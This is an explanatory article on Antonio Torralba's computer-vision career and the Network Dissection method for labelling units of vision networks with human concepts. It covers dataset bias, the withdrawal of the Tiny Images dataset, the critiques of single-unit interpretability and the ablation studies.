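# Antonio Torralba and Network Dissection: Finding Human Concepts in the Units of Vision Networks

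## Torralba, his public views on AI, and the networks he studies

Antonio Torralba is a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He works on computer vision, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) that tries to get computers to recognise what an image shows. Most of this work now uses neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples. They store what they learn as millions of numbers that nobody wrote by hand or can understand just by reading. For about a decade, Torralba's group has tried to find out what the individual parts of these networks respond to. Its best-known method, Network Dissection (2017), labels those parts with words such as "lamp" or "tree".

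Researchers call this kind of work interpretability. It matters to people concerned with AI safety because a network can score well on a test for reasons its makers didn't intend and can't learn from the score alone. The group has made three increasingly ambitious claims: that a part of a network detects something people have a name for, that this part affects what the network does, and that a sentence can describe it. Critics have challenged all three claims.

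Torralba earned a degree in telecommunications engineering from the Universitat Politècnica de Catalunya (UPC) in Barcelona in 1994 and a doctorate in Grenoble in 2000. He then went to MIT as a postdoctoral researcher and joined its faculty in 2007, according to *Acte d'investidura del Dr. Antonio Torralba com a doctor honoris causa* (2022), UPC's booklet for the ceremony at which it gave him an honorary doctorate. He was MIT director of the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab from 2017 to 2020 and the first director of the MIT Quest for Intelligence, a university-wide research programme, from 2018 to 2020 (MIT News, *Professor Antonio Torralba elected 2021 AAAI Fellow*). He has headed MIT's faculty of artificial intelligence and decision-making since 2020, and still held that post in February 2026, when Halpern (2026) reported his selection as an ACM Fellow in *Antonio Torralba, three MIT alumni named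 2025 ACM fellows*. He also wrote *Foundations of Computer Vision*, a textbook of more than 800 pages, with Phillip Isola and William Freeman (MIT EECS, *Antonio Torralba, three MIT alumni, named ACM Fellows*).

### What a convolutional neural network computes

To a computer, a grey image six pixels wide and six pixels high is a grid of 36 numbers. If the left half is black and the right half is white, every row is 0 0 0 1 1 1. A convolutional neural network (CNN) processes this grid with filters, which are smaller grids of numbers. One filter might be three by three, with −1 down its left column, 0 down the middle and 1 down the right. The network lays the filter over the top left corner of the image, multiplies each number in the filter by the pixel beneath it, and adds up the nine products. It then moves the filter by one pixel and repeats the calculation until it has covered every position.

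The sum is 0 where the filter covers only black, and also where it covers only white, because the three −1s and the three 1s cancel. The sum is 3 where the filter straddles the boundary, with black under its left column and white under its right. The filter fits into four positions across and four down, so the result is a four-by-four grid in which every row is 0 3 3 0. This grid, called an activation map, shows how strongly the filter responds at each place in the image. Here it marks a vertical edge down the middle. Most CNNs then turn negative sums into zeros. If the image went from white to black instead, the sums at the edge would be −3, and the map would contain only zeros after this step.

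Each filter is one unit of the network, which papers in this field often call a "neuron". A layer is a set of units, commonly dozens or hundreds, that take the same input and each produce an activation map. The next layer takes those maps as input instead of the image. If one map shows vertical edges and another shows horizontal edges, a second-layer unit can respond where both are strong, such as at the corner of a window. It also depends on a larger area of the image than a first-layer unit does, because a three-by-three patch of the first map depends on a five-by-five patch of pixels. Many layers up, a unit may depend on most of the image. The last layer produces scores for possible answers, such as "bedroom" and "kitchen".

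A person chose the filter in this example, but in a working CNN the filters are set by training. Training starts from random numbers and gradually adjusts them, using a great many labelled images, so that the network gives fewer wrong answers.

That is most of the arithmetic, and Torralba's reason for looking inside networks starts from its simplicity. In his acceptance speech at UPC in March 2022, he said that the equations describing neural networks are relatively simple, but that "the nature of the representation that they calculate remained hidden". The difficulty lies in the quantity, since the CNN that set off the deep-learning boom had 60 million trained numbers, according to *Large image datasets* (Prabhu and Birhane, 2020), a critique of the image collections behind such systems. Anyone can check a single multiplication in that network, but even checking all of them wouldn't show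 whether some unit in a late layer responds to beds.

Torralba said his group's approach was inspired by the methods neuroscientists use to study the brain. A neuroscientist can show an animal pictures and record which ones make a particular cell fire, or silence a patch of tissue and see what the animal can no longer do. Both methods also work on a CNN. They are easier there because software can record every activation map exactly, and an experimenter can switch a unit off, see what changes and switch it back on.

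The borrowing fits his career. He wrote his doctorate on vision and neuromorphic circuits, which are electronics modelled on nervous systems. He recalled in the same speech that the popular object detectors of the 1990s cut an image into thousands of pieces and tested each one separately for a face. He and the vision scientist Aude Oliva instead built the "gist" descriptor (2001), a short numerical summary of an entire scene. The idea came from studies proposing that people extract such a summary of a scene within the first 200 milliseconds of seeing it. He also used gist to model human eye movements.

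### Dataset bias

A CNN learns its filters from its training images, so the choice of images matters a good deal. Torralba spent much of the 2000s collecting and labelling such images. In 2006 he and Bryan Russell opened LabelMe, a website where anyone could outline and name the objects in a photograph. By 2011 he had doubts about all such collections, including his own.

Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, tested those doubts with a game called Name That Dataset, in which the player sees an image and has to say which of twelve well-known collections it comes from. If each collection were a fair sample of the visual world, this should be nearly impossible. They trained a simple classifier on 1,000 images from each collection and tried four ways of turning an image into numbers, including gist. The best version was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing,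 and its accuracy was still rising as they added training images. Most of their colleagues, given the three most recognisable images from each collection, got more than 75% right.

Part of the explanation is that the collections were built to cover different things. Some focused on whole scenes and others on single objects, and some on professional photographs rather than snapshots. So Torralba and Efros repeated the test using only cars cropped from five of the collections. The classifier still reached 61%, against 20% for guessing. Caltech-101 tended to show cars from the side, while ImageNet had many racing cars.

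A collection being recognisable does harm only when someone trains a system on it and uses that system elsewhere. In their second experiment, they measured this harm by training a classifier on each of six collections to pick out images containing a car, then testing each classifier on all six. The scores are average precision, which rises as a classifier more reliably ranks images with cars above images without them.

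| Training collection | Score on the same collection | Mean score on the other five |
|---|---|---|
| SUN09 | 28.2 | 19.8 |
| LabelMe | 34.0 | 24.5 |
| PASCAL | 35.2 | 32.6 |
| ImageNet | 57.4 | 34.4 |
| Caltech-101 | 96.9 | 26.7 |
| MSRC | 68.4 | 26.8 |
| Average | 53.4 | 27.5 |

The average score falls by about half when classifiers are tested on collections other than the one they were trained on. Caltech-101 exaggerates the drop, because its cars are so alike that a classifier trained on them scores nearly perfectly on that collection. Without that row, the averages are still 44.6 on the same collection and 27.6 on the others. Some test collections are also easier than others. When the task was to find people, classifiers trained on PASCAL or ImageNet did better on other collections than on their own, because Caltech-101 and MSRC were so easy. The size of any one drop therefore means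 little, but it is harder to dismiss the general pattern that the best training data for a collection is nearly always that same collection.

They also measured the mismatch by asking how many images from one collection it took to match the value of one image from another. For someone building a car detector for PASCAL, a LabelMe car was worth 0.26 of a PASCAL car. Modestly improving a detector trained with 1,250 PASCAL cars would have taken about 50,000 cars from LabelMe, Torralba's own project. The two judged the collections of the day "better than nothing, but not by much" as training material for systems that have to work in the real world.

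Torralba and Efros traced the problem to four sources. Selection bias comes from where the images were found, and capture bias from the habits of photographers. For example, an image search for "mug" returned almost only mugs with the handle on the right. Label bias arises because people use different words for the same thing, such as "grass" and "lawn". The fourth source, which they thought the most neglected, is the set of images that do not contain the object. Boats in photographs are nearly always on water, so unless the training set also has plenty of rivers and lakes without boats, a classifier can do well by learning to recognise water.

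The boat example shows how dataset bias and interpretability are connected. A classifier that has learned to recognize boats and one that has learned to recognize water can get the same score on the same test. Telling them apart requires either a test set in which boats and water don't always appear together or a look at what each classifier responds to.

Something similar has since happened to the game itself. In *What Are We Really Measuring?*, Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026) tested three modern networks on it, using three huge collections of web images, YFCC, CC and DataComp. The networks scored 84 to 87%, where guessing gives 33%. Twenty people who had tried the same task in an earlier study averaged only 45.4%, which would be odd if the networks were relying on what the pictures show. Saleknia and Sabokrou suspected they were relying on image size instead. The collections hold images of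 different original resolutions, and resizing them to a common format leaves faint traces. To check, they made 1,000 meaningless textures at 100 by 100 pixels, a size common in DataComp, and the networks assigned between 746 and 831 of them to DataComp. They also trained networks on only the traces, by resizing each image, restoring it and keeping the difference. Those networks scored 88 to 89%, slightly better than the ones trained on the pictures themselves.

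To measure differences in content alone, Saleknia and Sabokrou then grouped the images by similarity, using features from DINOv2, a network that largely ignores changes of size and colour. The groups matched the collections only 47% of the time. They conclude that content bias in these web collections is far smaller than the game suggests. The resolution finding is convincing, but the 47% figure probably understates the difference in content. Grouping sorts images by whatever varies most, such as whether they show dogs or buildings, and can miss a smaller but steady difference between collections. A simple classifier trained on the same DINOv2 features reached 67%, though some of that may come from leftover traces of resizing. *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024) reports that networks could still tell such collections apart after the images had been reduced to boxes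 around objects or to contours, which also suggests a larger difference in content.

So nobody has yet settled how much of the modern score comes from content. This doesn't affect the 2011 car experiment, which measured the drop in performance on the actual task, whatever its cause. But it does change how to interpret the game, because for years a high score counted as evidence about what images show, while the networks were using other cues.

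### The withdrawal of Tiny Images

One of the twelve collections in the original game was 80 Million Tiny Images, which Torralba had built with Rob Fergus and William Freeman. It held about 79 million pictures, each shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. A program had gathered them by searching internet search engines for nouns from WordNet, a database of English words begun at Princeton in 1985.

WordNet contains slurs, and the program searched for those too. In 2020 Vinay Prabhu, of the privacy start-up UnifyID, and Abeba Birhane, a doctoral student at University College Dublin, examined the resulting collection and found photographs filed under racist and misogynistic insults. Nearly 2,000 images were filed under a single racial slur, according to VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set*, and other categories included "rape suspect" and "child molester". As far as Prabhu and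 Birhane knew, nobody had audited the collection before.

Prabhu and Birhane objected to the lack of consent as well as the vocabulary. The creators of Tiny Images had reported that 23% of its pictures had people in them, which is about 18 million images. Prabhu and Birhane's table of large image collections lists zero pictures taken with consent for Tiny Images and for every other collection, including ImageNet and Places, the collection of scene photographs that Torralba's group created in 2015.

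After the press picked up a draft of the audit, Freeman, Torralba and Fergus took the collection offline at the end of June 2020. In a statement reproduced in The Next Web's *MIT removes huge dataset* (2020), they apologised and blamed the offensive content on automated collection that relied on WordNet nouns. They said they would not clean up and restore the collection because it had so many images, each so small that people have trouble seeing what is in it, that manual inspection could not guarantee the removal of every offensive one. They asked other researchers to stop using the collection and to delete their copies. They also wrote that offensive material alienates "precisely those that we are making efforts to include", a line quoted in *Tiny Images, Outsized Biases*.

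*Pitfalls in Machine Learning Research* (2020) argues that the scale that made the collection attractive also made it impossible to repair. The case also complicates the advice Torralba and Efros gave in 2011. They had observed that collections gathered automatically fared better than those gathered by hand, and their results on selection bias supported this. But their tests measured whether a classifier trained on one collection would work on another, so a collection with a slur for a category name could pass all of them.

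Withdrawing Tiny Images also had a limited effect, because researchers still use CIFAR-10, a much smaller subset of its pictures in ten harmless categories. Saleknia and Sabokrou used it in 2026 to check their method.

### Statements on responsibility, fear and regulation

Torralba's public remarks on AI and society are short and mostly come from interviews. The earliest one here dates from 2021, a year after the withdrawal. *Artificial intelligence (AI)*, an article in the magazine of Pompeu Fabra University in Barcelona, quotes him as saying that machines cannot make decisions that affect human beings, because "machines have no responsibility, which is an essential aspect of decision-making". In his view, a machine may offer a diagnosis, but a person has to assess what to do about it.

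This argument differs from the common one that machines make too many mistakes, because a more accurate machine still could not be held accountable. The argument's weakness is that the person who is accountable may be unable to judge the machine's output. A doctor who cannot tell what a diagnosis is based on can accept or reject it, and will be blamed either way, but has not really assessed it. For human responsibility to be more than a formality, somebody has to be able to find out what the machine based its output on.

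In the same article Torralba called machines "no more than a mirror of who we are". He saw this as an opportunity, because a system that reproduces people's defects can reveal biases they did not know they had and so help them correct those biases. He described an MIT course in which students look for gender bias in a system that has learned language from biased texts. The mirror comparison fits Tiny Images, whose categories came directly from an English word list, but it fits his 2011 results less well. ImageNet's racing cars and the right-handed mugs reflect the influence of search engines and photographers much more than society's prejudices. Someone who finds a bias in a network still has to work out whether it came from the world or from the way the data was collected.

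On 17 March 2025 the Catalan newspaper Ara published a longer interview, *Antonio Torralba* (2025). Asked whether people should be afraid of ChatGPT and its Chinese rival DeepSeek, he said no, because they are tools and fear keeps people away from something they would do better to approach and understand. He compared them to cameras. Owning cameras does not make him a good photographer, he said, and an artist will get much better pictures out of an image generator than other people will, because the artist knows how to judge the result and steer the machine. The comparison fits a system that hands each result back to a person better than one that takes a long series of steps before anybody looks.

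Torralba, who sits on Spain's international advisory board on AI, spoke briefly about regulation. He told Ara that every society decides according to its values, but that one that regulates heavily and also wants progress must fund the techniques that compliance requires. "Regulation, if not accompanied by funding, is a hindrance," he said. He did not say which rules he would keep or drop.

Torralba expected robotics to change the most over the next five to ten years, because the advances so far had been in software. He said the most sophisticated robot people had was a vacuum cleaner that sometimes gets stuck under a chair. In the 2022 speech, he had described research on the sense of touch as in its infancy and suggested that AI systems might need touch to learn for themselves. He did not discuss loss of control over AI or catastrophic risk in the speech or the two interviews, and that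 silence does not indicate a position on either.

The remark in the Ara interview closest to Torralba's research is that people can study artificial systems such as ChatGPT "as natural objects". He said that an engineer builds AI to carry out tasks, but he is more interested in AI as a way of understanding intelligence, for which the word "artificial" is secondary. Machines live in the same universe as animals and obey the same laws, he said, and some of the solutions that work in AI have begun to resemble those in biology, although he thought the two were still far apart. A biologist studying an unfamiliar organism begins by checking what each part responds to, without expecting to find a designer's plan for it.

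## When a unit counts as a detector of a concept

The group first found evidence that units can match everyday words in a network whose training labels did not include the things those words name. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) compared two copies of AlexNet, a CNN from 2012. One had learned to classify objects from 1.3 million ImageNet photographs, and the other had learned to classify scenes, such as "bedroom" or "art gallery", from 2.4 million photographs in Places.

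For each unit, the researchers picked the 60 images that activated it most strongly. They showed the region of each image that the unit responded to to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The workers named the theme they saw and marked any regions that didn't fit it. A unit's precision was the percentage of regions that fit. The researchers treated a unit as having a meaning only if its precision was above 75%, and about 60% of the units in each layer met that requirement.

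The scene network's last pooling layer, which shrinks the maps of the last convolutional layer, has 256 units. Fifteen of them responded to buildings, nine to people and six to lamps, each of these six responding most strongly to a different type of lamp. Objects that help tell scenes apart tended to have more units (a correlation of 0.84), while how common an object was correlated less strongly with its number of units (0.54). This suggests that the units appeared because detecting objects helps the network recognise scenes, as detecting beds helps it recognise bedrooms. But 115 of the 256 units did not detect objects, and Zhou and colleagues could not rule out that the network also relied on textures or parts.

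The method needed people to check every unit by looking at only the images that activated it most. If all of a unit's top 60 images contain lamps, people still can't tell from them how the unit responds to other lamps.

### How Network Dissection scores a unit

In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau, Zhou and colleagues replaced the raters with Broden, a set of labelled images they built from five existing collections. ADE20K, from Torralba's group, supplied scenes, objects and parts. Pascal-Context and Pascal-Part added more objects and parts, OpenSurfaces supplied materials, and the Describable Textures Dataset supplied textures. A program added colour names. Broden has more than 60,000 images and 1,197 concepts. Most labels apply to individual pixels, and one pixel can have several, so a pixel on a black cat's leg is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black". Scene and texture labels cover the whole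 image.

The procedure for one unit and one concept is as follows:

1. Run every Broden image through the network and record the unit's activation map.
2. Find the threshold that only the top 0.5% of the unit's activations exceed, counting every position in every image.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the labelled image, filling in the values between the original points. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the original map is only 13 by 13.
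4. Mark every pixel where the enlarged map reaches the threshold. These pixels are the unit's region, M. The pixels labelled with the concept are the concept's region, L.
5. Compute the intersection over union, adding up pixels over all images that have labels of the relevant kind: IoU = (pixels in both M and L) ÷ (pixels in M, L or both).
6. If the IoU is above 0.04, call the unit a detector of the concept.

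A unit that qualifies as a detector of several concepts is labeled with the highest-scoring one. To rate a whole layer, Bau and colleagues counted its "unique detectors", the different concepts assigned to at least one unit. Six lamp units therefore add only one to the count.

Suppose a unit's region covers 1,000 pixels, the concept's region covers 800, and they share 300. Together they cover 1,000 + 800 − 300 = 1,500 pixels, so the IoU is 300/1,500 = 0.20. Now suppose both regions cover 1,000 pixels and share only 80. The IoU is 80/1,920, or about 0.042, which still passes the threshold even though 92% of each region lies outside the other.

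The cut-off still requires far more overlap than chance would produce. A unit's region covers about 0.5% of all pixels, so if it fell at random it would cover about 5 of the concept's 1,000 pixels. An overlap of 80 is 16 times that. A "detector" in this sense is a unit with a clear statistical link to a concept, but the link may be far too weak for anyone to rely on the unit to find the concept. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, the longer journal version, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) report units that match buses and aeroplanes much better, with an IoU above 0.25.

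The labels also depend on the 0.5% threshold. The journal version describes one unit that responds to horses and another to paintings. When the researchers kept a larger share of each unit's activations, the best label for both became "brown". They chose the tight threshold because it brings out the more specific concept, but the label then describes only the unit's strongest activations.

### What the method found in the networks of 2017

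To check the labels, Bau and colleagues showed raters 15 images with highlighted patches for each unit and asked whether a given phrase described most of the patches. At AlexNet's last convolutional layer, raters accepted 71% of the method's labels, compared with 91% of labels that people had written. At the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. The method did worse there partly because Broden has too few words for simple patterns. These percentages cover only the units that people had been able to interpret, 194 of 256 in the last convolutional layer and 57 of 96 in the first.

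An automatic score made it possible to compare many networks. Those trained on scenes had more unique detectors than those trained on objects, probably because a scene contains many objects. Deeper designs also had more unique detectors than AlexNet. A network trained to colour in grey photographs had almost no units for colour, presumably because its input contained none.

Batch normalization, a common technique that rescales each unit's activations during training, considerably reduced the number of detectors but not accuracy, which was 50.5% with it and 50.0% without. Bau and colleagues suspected that the rescaling lets a network mix its units more freely as it learns. They based this guess on another experiment, in which they mixed the units deliberately.

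### The rotation test

At each position in an image, the 256 units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer produce 256 numbers, which define a point in a space with one axis per unit. A weighted mix of units, such as 0.6 of one plus 0.8 of another, is also a direction in that space, and it has its own activation map that can be scored against Broden. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues reported that random mixes were just as interpretable as single units, which, if true, would make labelling units rather arbitrary.

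Bau and colleagues tested this by rotating all the axes at random. With two units, one for lamps and one for trees, a 45-degree rotation would produce one axis that responds to both and another on which lamps raise the activation and trees lower it. The rotation loses no information, because reversing it recovers the original numbers. A network that reverses the rotation in its next step computes the same outputs as before.

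The 256 new axes matched 80% fewer concepts than the units did. If all directions were equally interpretable, the axes would have matched about as many, so some directions must be more interpretable than others. Two networks can therefore have identical outputs while differing greatly in how well their units match concepts.

Zhou and colleagues repeated the rotation ten times on each of two versions of AlexNet, one trained on scenes and one on objects, and the count dropped in both. Judging by its top images, one rotated axis seemed to respond consistently to heads, but its IoU over the whole collection was lower than that of the best single unit. This may help explain why the 2013 result was different.

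The argument is sound, but random directions are a weak baseline. The test shows that units match concepts better than random directions do, but it leaves open whether other directions match them better than units. Suppose a network represents lamps by two units acting together. Each might overlap with lamps well enough to pass 0.04, while a random direction, which mixes all 256 units, would not. The test would then give the same result even though the best direction for lamps combines two units.

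### The case against single units

In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) trained a set of weights over all the units in a layer for each Broden concept, so that the weighted combination would mark the concept's pixels as accurately as possible. They then used held-out images to compare the combination with the best single unit. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the combination did at least as well for 75.7% of concepts. When the task was only to say whether an image contained the concept, the figure was 88.1%.

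The mixes' advantage is partly unsurprising, since a mix can put all its weight on one unit and should do worse than that unit only when training goes wrong. Most of the cases where a mix did worse involved very small objects or concepts with few examples. The number of units the mixes needed is more telling. Accuracy at marking pixels peaked at about 8 units for materials and parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. Units also contributed to several concepts, and one seemed to respond to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows.

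Still, Fong and Vedaldi found that for about 82% of concepts in the last layer, units with a higher IoU also tended to get more weight in the trained combination of units, so single-unit scores are not meaningless. A trained combination also shows only that someone with labels for a concept can find information about it in the units. The network itself may never combine its units in that way.

Some units match no single word because the right label is a combination of words. In their 2020 work on compositional explanations, Jesse Mu and Jacob Andreas kept the IoU score but allowed labels that join concepts with "and", "or" and "not". Bau and colleagues had already found units that might need such labels, including one that responded to both horses and dogs and another that responded to white ellipsoids and jets. "Horse or dog" describes the first unit better than either word alone. The second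 may respond to something simpler that a list would miss, such as a pale, rounded shape.

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, made a harsher criticism by looking beyond the top images. One AlexNet unit seemed to be a near-perfect detector of Monarch butterflies because 59 of its top 60 images showed them. Those 59 were only 5% of the researchers' 1,241 Monarch images, and 72 of the 1,241 did not activate the unit at all. At the threshold that best balanced hits against false alarms, more than 99% of the images that passed showed something other than a Monarch.

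That last figure looks worse than it is, because only about one image in 580 showed a Monarch. A unit that wrongly responded to just 1% of the other images would still produce nearly six false alarms for every Monarch image. It is harder to find a similar explanation for the 5%.

Gale and colleagues also re-examined the units with the highest IoU for "bus" in three networks. None had a precision of 75%, and one had no buses among its top 60 images. This comparison is a little unfair to Network Dissection because ImageNet gives each picture only one label, so a bus in the background of a picture labelled as something else counts as an error. Network Dissection would count it as correct. But someone who reads "bus detector" would expect at least a few buses in the top 60. Gale and colleagues acknowledge that how selective a unit must be to be called a detector is a question of terminology.

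In 2022 Elhage and colleagues proposed that units might respond to unrelated things because a network represents more features than it has units, so features must share them. This hypothesis is called superposition. Two units have room for only two perpendicular directions, but three features can fit if their directions are 120 degrees apart. At most one of those three directions can line up with a unit. When one feature is present with strength 1, it produces a value of 1 along its own direction and −0.5 along each of the other two. The network can remove this interference by setting negative values to zero. When two features are present together at that strength, each has a value of 0.5 instead of 1, so sharing works well only if the features rarely occur together.

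The rotation test cannot rule out superposition. It compares the 256 units with other sets of 256 perpendicular directions. Superposition implies more than 256 directions, not all perpendicular, so no rotation could line them all up with the axes.

Bau and colleagues had already acknowledged much of this, writing that a concept will often align with a combination of several units and that a unit matching a concept missing from Broden will score badly. Their stated aim was to measure how closely single units align with concepts, and the critics' results are compatible with those measurements. But the results do count against calling a unit that aligns with a concept a "detector", and against assuming that the network stores its information about buses in the unit labelled "bus".

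### Newer tests and the turn to sparse autoencoders

The IoU score itself has held up fairly well. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested 18 ways of scoring a unit's label. They reasoned that a good score should fall if someone randomly deletes half of a concept's labels, making the concept too narrow, or adds as many false ones, making it too broad. IoU and only four other measures passed both tests.

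Judging a label by the top images alone failed completely to catch labels that were too broad. If a unit responds to pets, its top images all show animals, so "animal" looks as good a label as "pet". Both the 2014 study and the human check in the 2017 paper relied on top images, so the 71% acceptance rate is weak evidence on whether labels were too broad. On units whose function the researchers already knew, IoU identified correct labels less reliably than correlation (0.81 against 0.88, where 1 is perfect). The researchers think this is because IoU reduces every activation to on or off.

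Many researchers have switched from scoring units to using sparse autoencoders. These are small networks that learn a long list of directions from the data and rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few of them. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applies them to vision transformers, networks that process an image as a set of patches. If the superposition hypothesis is right, the learned directions, usually called features, should match concepts better than units do.

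Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, used such features because they consider single units too mixed. They also criticise Network Dissection for treating a match with a listed concept as the same thing as being understandable to people. In their test, people studied examples of a feature and then clicked where they expected it to respond in a new image. On a scale where chance is 50, features from a transformer trained on labelled images scored 86, and those from DINOv2 scored 71. People can often predict where a feature responds, but how well they do so depends heavily on the network. The experiment compared only networks, so it does not show that features do better than units.

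Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem to the one Fong and Vedaldi found. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) matched features to human labels on photographs of birds and everyday scenes. The method resembles Network Dissection's matching of units to concepts, but it works on whole images. Groups of up to three features consistently matched a concept better than the best single feature. For example, a "striped belly" may be split between a feature for stripes and one for bellies.

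Klotz and colleagues then edited images one attribute at a time, such as changing a bird's breast from plain to spotted, and checked whether the matching features responded. For one common type of autoencoder tested on the birds, a longer list of features improved the match with labels but made the response to edits much worse. Evidently, a feature can match a label because it responds to something that often appears with the concept. The same could be true of any unit that Network Dissection labels, since IoU also measures only whether two things occur together.

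Researchers don't yet agree on how to measure whether the new features are an improvement. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) found that the usual measures of interpretability for vision autoencoders don't correlate with one another or with a score that the team had checked against human judgement. The studies it cites as evidence that features are more interpretable than units are about language and protein models, and other studies it cites found the features unstable. For vision networks, the case against single units as the carriers of concepts is stronger than the case for any particular replacement.

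## Whether a detected concept matters to what the network does

A unit may respond whenever trees are present without the network using that response, just as a speedometer tracks a car's speed without affecting it. An IoU score measures only the response. To find out whether the network uses the unit, researchers have to follow its signal to the output, or interfere with the unit and see what changes.

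### Class activation maps

Torralba's group began by following the signal. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, rebuilt several CNNs so that the last convolutional layer leads almost directly to the answer. The network adds up all the numbers in unit k's activation map to get a total, F(k). It then multiplies each total by a learned weight and adds the results to get a score for class c:

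S(c) = Σₖ w(k, c) × F(k)

Since F(k) is itself a sum over places in the image, the same score can be split up by place instead of by unit. The part that comes from position (x, y) is

M(c, x, y) = Σₖ w(k, c) × f(k, x, y)

where f(k, x, y) is unit k's activation at that position. This grid is the class activation map. It shows which parts of the image raised the score, such as the toothbrush for "brushing teeth". The networks had learned only from labels for whole images, but the best one failed to locate the object in 37.1% of test images when allowed five guesses. AlexNet, trained with boxes drawn around the objects, failed in 34.2%.

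The formula also gives each unit's exact contribution. If a bed unit's total is 10 and its weight for "bedroom" is 0.3, it adds 3 points to the bedroom score. But the network's answer is the class with the highest score, so removing the unit doesn't change the answer if it adds 3 points to every other class too. Even if it adds points only to "bedroom", removing it doesn't change the answer for an image where "bedroom" leads by 5 points. The formula also covers only the last convolutional layer, because signals from earlier units pass through further layers that can amplify or cancel them. A contribution to one score therefore doesn't prove that the unit affects the network's answers. Testing that requires switching the unit off and counting how many answers change over many images.

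### The 2018 dispute over ablation

In *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), Morcos, Barrett and colleagues at DeepMind tested whether a unit's selectivity predicts its importance to the network, and got a discouraging result. They studied a small network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer CNN for CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer CNN for ImageNet. They gave each unit a selectivity score, (a − b) ÷ (a + b), where a is its average activation for the class that activates it most and b is its average for all the others. A unit that responds to only one class scores 1, and a unit that responds equally to all classes scores 0. They then fixed each unit's activation at zero and measured how much worse the network did on the whole test set.

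Morcos and colleagues found little evidence that removing more selective units did more damage to a network's performance. In the digit network, the correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so removing selective units tended to do less damage, though nearly all of this effect came from the early layers. In the ImageNet network, selective units mattered no more than others. Morcos and colleagues warned that methods that explain networks through highly selective units "may be misleading", but added that they had measured selectivity for classes and not for features such as trees.

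Torralba's group replied within months with *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018). They removed units one at a time from AlexNet and an 18-layer CNN and recorded the accuracy for each class separately. Removing a unit that responded to beds lowered AlexNet's overall accuracy on 365 kinds of scene only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points for "youth hostel" and 15 points for "bedroom". Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy for "waterfall" by 50 points. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy for at least one class by over 10 points, though removing any one of them lowered overall accuracy by less than 1 point.

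An invented example shows how both groups can be right. Suppose a network classifies 100 images from each of 100 classes and gets 60 right in every class. Without unit A, which responds only to waterfalls, it gets 50 fewer waterfall images right but 10 more fountain images, which it had mistaken for waterfalls. Overall accuracy drops by 0.4 points. Without unit B, which responds a little to everything, it gets one fewer image right in each class, so overall accuracy drops by 1 point. By overall accuracy, B matters more than twice as much as A, but without A the network recognises only 10 of the 100 waterfall images.

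Zhou and colleagues confirmed both halves of this pattern. Removing more selective units reduced overall accuracy less but reduced accuracy on the worst-hit class more. Any unit will look important to some class if the worst-hit of 365 is picked after the fact, so they repeated the test with randomly rotated directions in place of units. Removing these directions did less damage to the worst-hit class, even though that class was picked the same way.

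It was harder to predict which class would be hit worst. The researchers trained a simple classifier to predict a unit's worst-hit class from its IoU scores for all the Broden concepts, and it was right for 38.67% of the units in networks it had not seen. That is far better than guessing among 365 classes, but the classifier was still wrong for most units, so knowing what a unit responds to gives only a useful hint about its role.

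Leavitt and Morcos (2020) then asked whether a network needs selective units at all. In *Selectivity considered harmful*, they trained networks with a penalty for selectivity. A CNN for CIFAR-10 lost no accuracy when they cut its average selectivity by a factor of 2.5, and only about 2% when they cut it by a factor of 20, to nearly zero. Reducing selectivity in a different CNN raised its accuracy by more than 2% on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Training for more selectivity made every network worse.

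A network can work without class-selective units, but this doesn't show that an ordinary network makes no use of the ones it has. Class selectivity is also different from matching a concept. A unit that matches the concept "tree" has low class selectivity because it helps to recognise many classes, such as forests, parks and ski resorts.

### Which units a scene class depends on

The group's fullest test on a classifier is *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* by Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020). It tested VGG-16, a CNN with 512 units in its last convolutional layer, trained on 365 kinds of scene. For each kind, the researchers removed every unit in turn and measured how much worse the network became at telling that scene from the others. They ranked the units on training images and then removed groups of them on held-out images, so a unit couldn't look important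 just because of a fluke in the test set.

For "ski resort", the four most important units responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing those four cut accuracy from 81.4% to 64.0%. The effect of removing larger groups was as follows:

| Units removed | Ski resort against other scenes (chance: 50%) | All 365 scenes (chance: 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 20 most important to "ski resort" | 53.5% | 52.6% |
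| 492 least important to "ski resort" | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The pattern found for ski resorts held across classes. Averaged over all 365 classes, removing a class's top 20 units left accuracy at 53.0%, close to chance, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points. The units that were important to the most classes also tended to match concepts best, which fits the example of the tree unit.

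This is strong evidence that each class depends on a small group of units, but weaker evidence for the labels on those units, because the researchers picked the units by how much removing them hurt accuracy and looked up their concepts afterwards. Snow and mountains make sense for a ski resort, but a reader could probably have explained "sky" or "fence" too.

Bau and colleagues also studied adversarial attacks, which change an image too slightly for people to see but make a network give a wrong answer. One attack made the network classify a ski resort as a bedroom. It lowered the activations of units for snow, mountains, houses and trees, and raised those of units for beds, heads and sofas. Over 1,000 attacked images, the units that changed most were those that ablation had identified as important to the true class or the false one. This supports the ranking independently, because the attacks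 didn't involve switching off any units.

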